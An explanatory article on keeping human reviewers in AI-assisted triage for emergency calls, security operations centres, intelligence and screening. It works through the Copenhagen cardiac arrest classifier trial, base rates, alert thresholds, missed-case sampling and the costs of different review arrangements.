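# Human-in-the-loop design for AI in security and emergency analysis

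## What is a human in the loop, and why do these agencies need one?

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated system's output takes effect. In emergency and security work, software sorts incoming calls, network alerts, intercepted messages or camera images and marks the ones that may matter. A reviewer, who may be a dispatcher, analyst, screener or officer, then decides what to do about them. Agencies use the software because they receive far more material than their staff can examine. They keep the reviewer partly to catch the software's mistakes and partly so that someone is accountable for the outcome.

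### A call to 112

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. In 2018 and 2019, the service ran a program that monitored calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

A call to 112, the emergency number, goes first to the police, who bring a medical dispatcher on to the line, usually a nurse and otherwise a paramedic. While the caller talked, the program transcribed the speech and fed the text to a classifier, a second program that estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest. The classifier updated its estimate every second, using everything said so far. When the estimate passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen to signal that the case might need human attention.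 In calls that did concern a cardiac arrest, the alert appeared after 83 seconds on average.

The dispatcher could ignore the program's warning. A dispatcher who believed the warning was instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once, and would also talk the caller through chest compressions. The program gave no reasons for its score, so the dispatcher had only the warning itself to weigh against what the caller was saying. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the program as an example of medical AI without explanations.

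The dispatcher was in the loop because no ambulance left on the program's output alone. If the program had sent the ambulance itself and the dispatcher could have called it back, the dispatcher would have been on the loop, which means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In either design the work is triage, which means sorting cases by urgency when staff cannot handle all of them at once. For example, a suspected cardiac arrest goes ahead of a broken wrist.

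Some American emergency call centres already let software act alone on less urgent lines. A March 2025 fact sheet from CISA, the US cyber security agency, describes AI in these centres as a decision-support tool, but it also lists Jefferson County, Colorado, where an AI assistant processes up to 40% of the calls for service on administrative lines. In a case like that, a person is on the loop only if someone is watching the assistant.

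### The numbers and the two human failings

Four measures recur in debates about such systems, and the Copenhagen trial illustrates each. The program processed 169,049 calls, and a national registry later confirmed that 1,110 of them were cardiac arrests.

| Measure | Meaning | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all calls that were cardiac arrests | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Sensitivity | Share of the arrests that the program flagged or the dispatcher recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
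| Specificity | Share of the other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the flagged calls that were arrests | 17.8% | 55.8% |

More than four in five of the program's alerts were false (bottom row), although it was right about 97.4% of the calls that were not arrests. Arrests were so rare that even a small error rate among all the other calls produced more false alerts than correct ones.

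The Copenhagen program learned from recordings of past calls. Anomaly detection systems instead flag cases that depart from a learned or stated picture of what is normal. For example, a system might flag an employee's account that has only ever logged in from one office during working hours if it downloads the payroll file from abroad at three in the morning. Because that picture doesn't include what an attack looks like, the flagged activity may just be the employee working to a deadline while on holiday.

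Reviewers can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, either by following bad advice or by missing what it did not flag. For example, an analyst might close an alert unread because the software wrongly scored it as minor. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list over-reliance on such scores among the habits that analysts develop under a steady stream of poor alerts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that over-reliance on language models was a central concern among security staff.

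Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. The Copenhagen dispatchers had an alert on their screens in 318 confirmed cardiac arrests and failed to recognise 22 of them. Those misses could reflect aversion, but they could equally reflect sensible doubt that happened to be wrong. The program was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests but not at avoiding false alarms, and a dispatcher who has learned that most alerts are false has a decent reason to discount the next one. Experiments that control what people know about the machine are a better way to tell the two apart.

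### Four kinds of work

Emergency call-takers and dispatchers handle voice calls and some text messages. American centres received 215.2 million calls in 2024, according to the County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania's *911 Calls* (2026), which draws on federal reports. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)575* (2024) gives a figure of 285 million for the European Union. Many of these calls need no ambulance or patrol car. In Malta, nearly half of the calls were inappropriate, false or abandoned, according to Malta Daily's *Over 384,000 Emergency 112 Calls Were Made In 2025*.

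Emergency call-takers have very little time. A Los Angeles police report (LAPD, 2026) cites a state-mandated standard of answering 90% of calls within 15 seconds. The department received 2.95 million emergency calls in 2024 and answered 2.40 million. Some of the other callers presumably hung up, but people do so partly because nobody answers. The average 911 call in Pennsylvania lasts 121 seconds, according to the Commonwealth, and its centres reported that a fifth of their call-taker posts were vacant in 2025. A missed emergency can leave a bystander next to a dying person with nobody to explain how to do chest compressions. A false alarm ties up an ambulance that somebody else may need.

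In network defence, a team called a security operations centre monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alerts from detection software about possible intrusions. At the first stage, which *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) calls tier-1 triage, an analyst either closes each alert or escalates it. These analysts are often junior. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about fourteen months of research inside a large university's centre, which had between 10 and 20 student analysts at any time, alongside two full-time analysts and two managers.

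Published figures for daily alerts vary widely, probably because they count alerts at different stages of sorting. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation, but also cites reports of well over ten thousand. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at one working centre. According to the summary of their data in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% came from true attacks, 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

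No team reads all of that by hand. In the centre that *SherAgent* (2026) describes, automatic filtering cuts thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds. An analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each serious one, so one person can handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour shift. False alarms mostly waste that time, but they also gradually wear down analysts' attention, which practitioners call alert fatigue.

A miss can do much more harm, and it can happen even when the software raises a correct alert, if nobody is free to act on it. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes one such case. In March 2023 an employee of Capita, an outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes the company's systems had raised a high-priority alert and taken some automatic action. Capita aimed to respond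 to such alerts within one hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device. In that time the attacker gained a hold on the network, and went on to steal the personal information of 6.6 million people. Capita apparently had only one analyst on each shift, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*. The regulator found that weak controls on administrator accounts also contributed, and that Capita had not fixed them despite at least three warnings.

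**Intelligence analysis.** Analysts interpret intercepted communications, satellite images and public reporting, and decide whom to warn. The volume of material is hard to estimate because agencies publish so little. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a US national security outlet, the National Security Agency's language software identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, which lets analysts triage "millions" of intercepted communications. This is a commentator's round number with no time period, so it indicates only the rough scale.

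According to the same commentary, an analyst may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds and then wait hours or days while other agencies coordinate, check the sourcing or approve the product. A missed threat may become an attack that nobody warned of. A false alarm may put an innocent person under investigation or lead a government to act on a threat that does not exist. The secrecy of the work makes either kind of mistake harder for outsiders to discover.

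**Screening by camera, scanner or sensor.** A device scans bags, bodies and faces, and a security officer checks what it flags. In congressional testimony, McNeill (2026, *Oversight Hearing*) reported that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened about 907 million people in 2025, along with 2.1 billion carry-on bags and 480 million bags for the hold. Real finds are rare. In 2024, the TSA found 6,678 firearms in 2.1 billion carry-on bags, or about one for every 314,000 bags. The officer usually has only seconds to decide while a queue waits. A miss may let a weapon on to an aircraft, while a false alarm causes a bag search and a delay.

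A false alert from a police camera can lead an officer to stop the wrong person. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports that more than three million faces passed the London force's cameras in a year and produced 12 false alerts. By the force's own count, that is a specificity above 99.999%. The figure doesn't measure sensitivity, so we can't tell from it how many wanted people passed without an alert. The errors also may not fall evenly across ethnic groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's finding that eight out of 10 false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the force said the sample was very small. An officer who gets an alert has to decide whether to stop somebody who is already walking away.

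### Two reasons for keeping a person

One reason for human review is that people catch machine errors. Researchers can test this claim using cases whose true answer comes out later. They need to count both the machine's mistakes that the reviewer corrects and the right answers that the reviewer overturns, because a reviewer who does plenty of both may not improve the system's results.

Blomberg and colleagues made such a count in Copenhagen, calculating what would have happened had dispatchers seen and obeyed every alert. They would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but in 32 of these the researchers had deliberately hidden the alert as part of the trial, so the dispatcher had nothing to overrule. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Human judgement therefore stopped many machine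 errors from being acted on, but it also overrode some correct alerts. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many extra ambulance runs an earlier start to chest compressions is worth, and reasonable people could disagree about the number. But the numbers of extra runs and additional arrests recognised can be measured, and they could differ in another city or with a better program.

The other reason is that someone must answer for the decision. If no ambulance comes, or the police stop the wrong man, the people affected want an explanation from somebody who had the power to decide otherwise and who can face consequences. Even if a camera system never made a mistake, a person stopped because of it could fairly ask who had decided to stop him, and could object to hearing that nobody had. This reason has to be defended as a claim about what institutions owe people, because no error rate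 could confirm or refute it.

The need for someone to answer for a system does not by itself show that a person must check each case. A company, a police force or a minister can answer for a system even if no person has reviewed its individual alerts. In the Capita case, the regulator fined the company. A reviewer who does check each case may also be poorly placed to answer for it. The Copenhagen dispatcher who heeded an alert could report that it had come up, but the program gave no reason for it.

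The two reasons can therefore lead to different arrangements. To catch errors, an agency should use reviewers only where they do better than the machine. An agency that wants someone to answer for each decision will keep the reviewer even where the machine does better alone, and it should then give that reviewer enough time, information and authority to take real responsibility for the decision.

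## How does an AI system decide what an analyst sees?

Software makes several decisions about a case before a reviewer sees it. The system takes in raw material, converts it into a form it can score, merges duplicates, scores each case, drops those that score too low and displays the rest. Each step discards information, and later steps can use only what earlier steps kept.

### The filter, step by step

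A system can score only the material that reaches it. During the Copenhagen trial, the emergency service received 226,130 calls, but the cardiac arrest program was down for part of the time and processed only 169,049 of them, so a quarter of the calls had no machine check. Blomberg and colleagues found that the outages were spread evenly across the day and between arrests and other calls, so they didn't distort the trial.

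The gaps in network defence are less random. Yang and colleagues compared alerts from a network monitor at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre with 11 successful attacks there between 2018 and 2022. Four of the attacks set off no relevant alert. The monitor analyses traffic, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies a few meeting notes creates very little odd-looking traffic.

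Next, the system converts the raw material into a form that a program can score, which for a phone call is usually a transcript. Suppose a dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing and the caller answers "uh-uh". In evaluations covered by *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, Google and Amazon systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong in over 90% of cases, typically by dropping or distorting them. A classifier using such a transcript may miss the answer to the most important question in the call. Telephone audio adds to the problem. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* found that, in the recordings it analysed, machine transcripts of telephone speech averaged 180 words, while human transcripts averaged 337. That work dates from 2022, and newer systems probably drop less.

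Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, can hide these failures because it counts every word equally. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 transcription models and found that the error rate for symptom words was sometimes high even when the overall error rate was low. *Beyond WER* (2026) proposes a more useful measure, the number of cases that a system rates as less severe than they are only after noise has corrupted the transcript. Transcripts may also be least reliable for some callers when they are most distressed. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for Caribbean emergency services, speakers of Caribbean English tend to shift towards creole under acute stress, and speech recognition performs worst on creole.

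The system describes a network alert by a set of features, such as its type, source, destination and timing, and the importance of the machine involved. It can't consider facts that nobody has recorded as features. For example, a security team may know that a machine with a weak encryption key is about to retire and no longer connects to the public internet. Without that information, the system would score the machine's alerts like any other machine's.

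Merging duplicate alerts spares analysts a lot of repetition but removes detail. When an attacker probed 200 machines at the Illinois centre, the monitor recorded one alert and left out the list of targets. Of 14.4 million alerts, only 52% identified a target. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets by searching the centre's connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those logs after two years to save space, so an investigator who starts after that cannot repeat the search.

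The system then scores each case and displays either the cases that pass a threshold or those that rank highest. If the display shows only the word "malicious", the analyst cannot tell whether the score barely passed the threshold or came close to certainty. A summary by a language model also acts as a filter, since an analyst may never read what it omits.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detection

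Systems score cases in three main ways. One is a fixed rule, which flags anything that matches a written pattern. Analysts can read the rule and see exactly why it flagged a case, but someone has to think of the pattern first, and the idea often comes from an attack. At the Illinois centre, an intruder used a stolen account to run cryptocurrency-mining software, and the network monitor raised no alert. The centre then wrote a rule for mining, which later caught an internal account mining.

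Rules also fire on harmless activity that fits the pattern. One rule looked for outside web domains hosted on the centre's machines, which can indicate that an intruder has taken over a machine. It produced 1.4 million harmless alerts because the centre hosts websites for joint projects with other organisations. The centre let the rules it trusted most block internet addresses automatically, which put people on the loop. These rules handled 44.9% of all alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. Based on figures from Yang and colleagues, nearly four in ten of even those alerts had a legitimate cause, such as a test by an outside security firm working with the centre.

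A classifier learns from past cases labeled, for example, "attack" or "harmless". It can combine many weak signs that no rule-writer would think to put together, but it also learns any errors in the labels. In alert screening, the labels are often analysts' own earlier decisions. If a tired analyst once closed a real attack as harmless, the classifier learns to score similar attacks as harmless, and the next analyst may never get the chance to correct the mistake. Ndichu and colleagues warn that techniques for extending a small number of labels to more cases do not correct these errors, since they spread them too.

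Better labels can be hard to get. Yang and colleagues worked through the Illinois alerts with two of the centre's analysts and still could not explain 23.7% of them. Some of those alerts may belong to attacks that nobody noticed, so labelling them "harmless" would be a guess. Emergency medicine has an advantage because a hospital diagnosis or a national registry can show what was wrong with the patient, whatever the dispatcher thought.

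A classifier may also learn patterns that hold in only one organisation. If a particular machine runs the local security scans, its traffic is always harmless in the training data, and the classifier may treat that machine's address as a sign of safety. The same address would not indicate safety in another organisation. Only one of the 87 main studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues tested a system in more than one environment, and that study was by some of the survey's authors.

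Anomaly detection needs no labelled attacks, which makes it attractive for detecting new ones, but much of what it flags is harmless. The most persistent source of apparent attacks on the Illinois centre, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. Other odd traffic came from web crawlers and from scanners that other parts of the institution ran without telling the security team.

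Dangerous activity can also look normal. Seven of the 11 successful attacks on the centre went through existing user accounts. Researchers log in to the centre from all over the world, so a thief who connects from abroad with a valid password looks like an ordinary user. Unusual activity can still be a useful clue. All three attacks that Yang and colleagues could check in detail involved rare combinations of alerts. Three attacks are too few to show how often this clue would work, but a rare combination could reasonably move a case up the queue.

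All of these methods get weaker when an opponent adapts to them. An attacker who knows that a rule fires after a certain number of connections can stop just short of that number. An attacker who can guess what a classifier has learned can disguise an intrusion to resemble cases labelled harmless. An intruder can evade anomaly detection by increasing an activity slowly until the system treats it as normal, or by doing nothing for a while. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a server at the Illinois centre at 3:42 in the morning without raising an alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. If the intruder had waited instead of scanning, the centre might not have noticed the break-in for much longer.

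Builders can make a system harder to fool. Ndichu and colleagues cite R-CAID, a detector designed to resist such attackers. It scored 0.99 in normal conditions and 0.94 against an attacker who knew how it worked, on a scale where 1 means that a detector ranks every attack above every harmless event. Few of the other systems in their survey have been tested this way. Deliberate evasion is mostly not a problem for emergency call centres, because people reporting a cardiac arrest are not trying to hide it.

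Even without an opponent, a once-accurate system can become wrong because data changes over time, which is called drift. Early in 2022, for example, alerts at the Illinois centre surged as people scanned the internet for Log4j, a newly disclosed software flaw. A classifier trained a few months earlier would never have seen such traffic. Tests that mix old and new cases tend to overstate a system's accuracy, so a fair test uses only cases newer than the training data, as in real use. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* used calls from 2015 to 2020 to build a stroke classifier and calls from 2021 to test it.

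Drift is sometimes small. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest program had a sensitivity of 84.1% on recorded calls and 85.0% in live use, and its specificity also changed little.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a stable and accurate system raises mostly false alerts when real cases are rare, as the Copenhagen program did. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 were cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 of the arrests. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,370. About 944 of its roughly 5,310 alerts were therefore real, which matches the reported positive predictive value of 17.8%.

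These totals do not exactly match the trial's flow chart, which counts 5,847 alerts. The accuracy figures may leave out some calls that the flow chart includes, such as calls where the arrest happened in front of an ambulance crew. The difference has little effect on the positive predictive value, which would be about 16% if all the additional alerts were false.

Now suppose that the same program, with the same accuracy, worked where cardiac arrests were ten times rarer.

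| | Copenhagen | Ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 1,110 | 111 |
| Other calls | 167,939 | 168,938 |
| True alerts | 944 | 94 |
| False alerts (to the nearest ten) | 4,370 | 4,390 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 2.1% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all calls were already harmless. But true alerts fall by 90%, so a dispatcher would see about 47 false alerts for every true one. For 17.8% of alerts to be true again, the program would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2.6% to about 0.26%.

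Network defence is harder still. Of the 14.4 million alerts that the Illinois centre's monitor raised between December 2020 and July 2022, 1,114 came from successful attacks. A second filter with the Copenhagen program's accuracy would pass on about 650 false alerts a day and fewer than two true ones. That average overstates the number of true alerts on most days, because 1,101 of the 1,114 came from a single break-in in November 2021. On almost all other days, every alert the analysts saw would be false or would concern a failed attack.

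A change in the base rate also changes what an individual score means. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to correct for this. The correction is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that a case is real divided by the probability that it is not. The corrected odds are the score's original odds multiplied by the odds of the new base rate and divided by the odds of the old one. If a call in Copenhagen has a 20% probability of being a cardiac arrest, its odds are 0.25. Where arrests are ten times rarer, the same call has odds of about 0.025, or a probability of 2.4%. The correction assumes that only the base rate differs, and that callers describe a cardiac arrest the same way in both places.

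### Where to set the threshold

An agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more real cases. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake is. Let C_false be the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a miss, measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

Suppose that a case has probability p of being real. If the system raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the alert may be false. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alert is the better choice when

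(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This version of the rule includes only the harm from wrong decisions. Elkan's general version can also include the burden of correct ones, since even a justified alert takes up someone's time.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) work through an example in which a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed attack as a loss of 10. The threshold for examining an alert is then 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9.1%. An alert with a 15% chance of being real passes, because ignoring it has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 0.85 for examining it. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is only 0.5 for ignoring the alert and 0.95 for examining it, so it does not pass. Many programs use a 50% threshold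 by default, which treats a missed attack as no worse than a wasted investigation, an assumption few security teams would accept.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the 9.1% threshold on a standard network traffic dataset. One of their two classifiers missed 27,400 attacks at a 50% threshold and 77 at 9.1%, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The result is in the direction the rule predicts, but we can infer little from its size about a working security centre. The test data contained tens of thousands of attacks, so the lower threshold could prevent far more misses than it would in a real centre, where attacks are extremely rare. Chowdhury and Tanvir also simulated the analysts, using formulas that escalated every alert above a given score.

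The rule requires scores that work as probabilities. If a system gives 100 cases a score of 0.2, about 20 of them should be real. Many classifiers fail this test even when they rank cases roughly correctly. Elkan notes that one common type, the naive Bayesian classifier, usually produces scores too close to 0 or 1. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore calibrated the scores, adjusting them against known outcomes, before they applied the threshold.

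The harm from an error may also differ between cases. Missing an intruder on a server that holds medical records is worse than missing one on an empty test machine, so the medical server should have a lower threshold. An agency that uses one threshold for everything treats all misses as equally bad.

The rule so far assumes that analysts have time to examine every alert worth examining, which they usually don't. After automatic blocking, the Illinois centre still had about 13,764 alerts a day for a team of nine. If each alert took 10 to 20 minutes, as serious alerts do at another centre, nine people doing nothing else could examine 216 to 432 in an eight-hour shift. Analysts can dismiss many alerts much faster than that, but not the thirty or more times faster needed to get through them all.

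Suppose 1,000 alerts a day pass the 9.1% threshold and the team has time for 300. If every alert takes equally long to examine, the team should examine the 300 with the highest probabilities. If the 300th has a probability of 30%, the effective threshold is 30%, even though both mistakes are as serious as before.

What has changed is that each investigation now uses up time that could have gone to another alert. With the costs above, examining an alert that has a 30% chance of being real avoids an expected loss of 3 and wastes an expected 0.7, for a net gain of 2.3. Any alert that takes its place must be worth at least as much. If T stands for this value of a reviewer's time, the rule becomes

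p > (C_false + T) / (C_false + C_miss)

which here gives 3.3 / 11, or 30%. When the team has time to spare, T is zero and the original rule returns. The other 700 alerts were worth examining on the costs alone, so their number tells a manager what the staff shortage is costing. A ranked list has the same effect without anyone choosing a threshold, since analysts simply stop when the shift ends. An alert that somebody would have examined on a quiet Tuesday may then go unread on a busy Wednesday.

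### Cases below the threshold

Reviewers can identify false alerts by examining them, but they don't normally learn about real cases that the system failed to flag. An agency that counts only reviewed alerts can therefore calculate the system's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. The system could miss half of all real cases, and the review team's records might show no sign of a problem.

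In Copenhagen, the national cardiac arrest registry showed that the program had failed to flag about 166 arrests. Security centres have no such registry, so they can count only the missed attacks that someone later finds. Four known attacks on the Illinois centre set off no relevant alert. Users reported two of them, and other people or tools found the rest.

An agency without a registry can examine a random sample of the cases that the system did not flag. It estimates the number of missed cases as follows:

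missed cases = (real cases in the sample / size of the sample) × all unflagged cases

The miss rate is then the number of missed cases divided by the total of missed cases and true alerts. The sensitivity is 100% minus the miss rate.

The Copenhagen figures show how this would work without a registry. The program left about 163,700 calls unflagged. Suppose reviewers examined 20,000 of these at random and found 20 cardiac arrests, or one in 1,000. They would then estimate about 164 missed arrests among all the unflagged calls. With 944 true alerts, the estimated miss rate would be 164 / (164 + 944), or 14.8%, close to the true figure of 15%. By chance, another sample of the same size might easily contain 14 arrests or 27. A reasonable 95% range for the miss rate is about 10% to 21%.

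A small sample would be almost useless. Only about one unflagged call in 1,000 was an arrest, so a sample of 1,000 calls would have a better than one in three chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n cases contains no real ones, the true share could still be as high as 3/n. For a sample of 1,000, that would mean up to about 490 missed arrests and a miss rate of 34%.

Reviewing 20,000 cases at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. An agency can make better use of that time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. It must then weight the cases to correct for the uneven sampling. If it examines one in ten cases near the threshold and one in 1,000 elsewhere, each real case it finds near the threshold counts as ten, and each one it finds elsewhere counts as 1,000. It should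 still sample some of the lowest-scoring cases, because a well-disguised attack may be among them.

The sample must also come from early enough in the chain. A security centre that samples only the alerts its filter suppressed will learn nothing about attacks that never raised an alert. To find those, it has to sample the underlying network logs, and the reviewer has to recognise an attack in them without the help of an alert.

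## Where can the human check go, and what does each place cost?

An agency can have a person check a system's output before it takes effect, after it takes effect, or only in some cases. Suppose software finds signs that a thief has taken over an employee's account, and the usual response is to lock the account. An analyst could be involved in five main ways:

- The software proposes the lock, and nothing happens until an analyst approves it.
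- The software locks accounts that are almost certainly stolen, ignores those that almost certainly aren't, and passes the rest to an analyst. This is deferral.
- An analyst examines the account without seeing the software's verdict, and a second analyst settles any disagreement.
- The software locks the account at once, and an analyst who is watching can unlock it.
- The software locks the account, and somebody reviews a batch of past locks at the end of the month.

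An analyst who approves every account lock is in the loop, while one who can only undo locks is on the loop. With deferral, a person is in the loop for the uncertain accounts and is not involved in the others.

The software may also do a lot of work before anyone makes a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four jobs that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each job fully, partly or not at all. The Copenhagen program gathered and analysed information, but the dispatcher still chose the action and carried it out. The automatic blocking at the Illinois supercomputing centre covers all four jobs.

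The separation matters because a person may control the action and still depend on the machine for everything they know about the case. The Copenhagen dispatcher could hear the caller. An analyst who reads only a language model's summary of the logs has the same power to say no, but much less evidence for deciding whether to.

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by how it affects people's performance, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. That effect is hard to predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems. The four jobs therefore describe a design well, but a trial is a better way to find out whether it works.

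### What a veto costs

A reviewer who must approve every alert can stop a false alarm but cannot add a case that the system missed. This kind of review therefore cannot raise the number of real cases that the agency acts on, and it lowers that number whenever the reviewer rejects a real case by mistake.

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) use a simulation to quantify this trade-off. Their system flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. The analyst confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Alerts that no analyst reviews take effect automatically.

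Let c be the share of alerts that analysts review, chosen at random. Of the attacks that the system flags, a share (1 − c) goes through unreviewed and a share 0.90c goes through after review, which adds up to 1 − 0.10c. The same reasoning for false alerts gives 1 − 0.95c. So

share of attacks acted on = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10c)

share of harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95c)

With no review, these are 98.4% and 14.3%. With full review, they are about 88.5% and 0.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues chose the input values as plausible illustrations and did not test anything on real analysts, so the results show how the trade-off works but not how large it is in practice.

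Suppose 100 of 10,000 events are attacks. Without review, the system acts on about 98 attacks and 1,416 harmless events. With full review, it acts on about 89 attacks and 71 harmless events. The analysts remove about 1,345 false alarms but also dismiss about 10 attacks the system would have acted on, or one attack for every 137 false alarms removed.

Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is worthwhile if a missed attack does less than 137 times as much harm as a false alarm. It is clearly worthwhile at the 10-to-1 ratio that Chowdhury and Tanvir used. It may not be if the automatic action only blocks an internet address for an hour and a miss could expose millions of people's records. The break-even ratio also depends on the share of events that are attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a share of 2%, which would double the number of attacks lost and lower the ratio to about 68.

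Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alerts to review lies somewhere between none and all, but their two formulas do not support this. For a given alert threshold, each additional alert reviewed removes the same expected number of false alarms and adds the same expected number of missed attacks. So if reviewing one alert is worthwhile, the agency should review them all, and otherwise it should review none. The best share could fall in between if analysts became less accurate as they reviewed more, or if they started with the alerts where they could help most. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out both possibilities.

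### Two judgements instead of one

The trade-off reverses if the agency acts whenever either the machine or the person raises the alarm. The person then reviews the events the machine did not flag, 8,486 in the example. If the person is as accurate on these events as on the alerts, the chance that both miss an attack is 0.016 × 0.10, or 0.16%. The agency acts on 99.8 attacks on average instead of 98.4, but the person also adds 424 false alarms, about 295 for each additional attack found.

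Blomberg and colleagues' calculation for Copenhagen, with its 28 or so additional ambulance runs for each additional cardiac arrest recognised, was of this kind.

An agency can also have the machine and a person judge every event separately, with a third judge deciding when they disagree. In the example, they disagree on about 1,780 events, of which 11 are attacks. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that every reviewer is as accurate as the simulated analyst and that all errors are independent. The table also includes a variant of the veto that takes less work, in which a second reviewer looks at every alert that the first one wants to dismiss.

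| Arrangement | Attacks acted on, out of 100 | False alarms acted on | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 98.4 | 1,416 | 0 |
| Person alone | 90.0 | 495 | 10,000 |
| One reviewer can veto an alert | 88.6 | 71 | 1,514 |
| Two reviewers must agree to veto an alert | 97.4 | 138 | 2,869 |
| Either machine or person may raise the alarm | 99.8 | 1,840 | 8,486 |
| Machine and person judge separately, a third settles disagreements | 98.7 | 159 | 11,780 |

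The third judge makes the combined result much better than the machine or the person alone, but somebody has to examine all 10,000 events first. That may be possible for a few hundred scanned bags, but it is not feasible for millions of network events. The second look at dismissed alerts gets most of the benefit with a quarter of the work. Compared with a single reviewer's veto, it recovers about nine attacks but requires 1,355 more reviews and produces 67 more false alarms. At ten minutes each, the extra reviews take around 25 hours for each attack recovered.

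All of these gains shrink if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The attacks a machine misses often look ordinary, as a login with a stolen password does, and a person may well miss them too. If the person catches only three in ten of them instead of nine in ten, the "either" rule finds half an attack more than the machine alone but still adds 424 false alarms. Two analysts with the same training and the same notes may also dismiss the same alert for the same bad reason. If the second analyst catches only half of the attacks that the first one dismissed, the two-reviewer veto acts on 93.5 attacks instead of 97.4.

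Automation bias also violates the assumption that human and machine errors are independent, so a person who is meant to give a separate judgement should record it before seeing the machine's.

### Passing on only the uncertain cases

Deferral saves reviewers' time by letting the software settle the easy cases. In the simplest version, the software ignores cases below a lower threshold, acts on cases above an upper one, and passes those in between to a person.

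The thresholds follow from the costs. As before, take a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed attack, and let p be the probability that a case is real. If the software decides, the expected loss is 10p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. If the simulated analyst decides, the analyst misses 10% of attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless cases. With T again standing for the value of the analyst's time, the expected loss is

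(10 × 0.10 × p) + 0.05 × (1 − p) + T

Suppose T is 0.2. For a case with a 15% chance of being real, the analyst's expected loss is about 0.39, compared with 0.85 if the software acts alone, so the software should defer. By the same comparison, it should ignore cases with p below 2.8%, act alone on those above 38.5%, and defer everything in between.

When the team gets busier, T rises and the band narrows. At a T of 0.5, the software should defer only cases between 6.1% and 23.1%. If T exceeds about 0.77, it should defer nothing and use the single threshold of 9.1% for every case.

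This calculation assumes that the analyst is equally accurate on every kind of case, but no analyst is. Learned deferral drops that assumption by training a model on the details of past cases, their true answers and the person's decisions. The model learns to estimate how likely the software and the person each are to be wrong about a new case, and passes the case to the person if the person has the lower expected loss.

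The software may then defer a case even when its own score is extreme. For example, a deferral model can learn from past cases that analysts do better than the software on alerts from certain machines, perhaps because they have information about those machines that the software lacks. It can also learn to keep a case that is difficult for the software if analysts have done no better than chance on similar ones.

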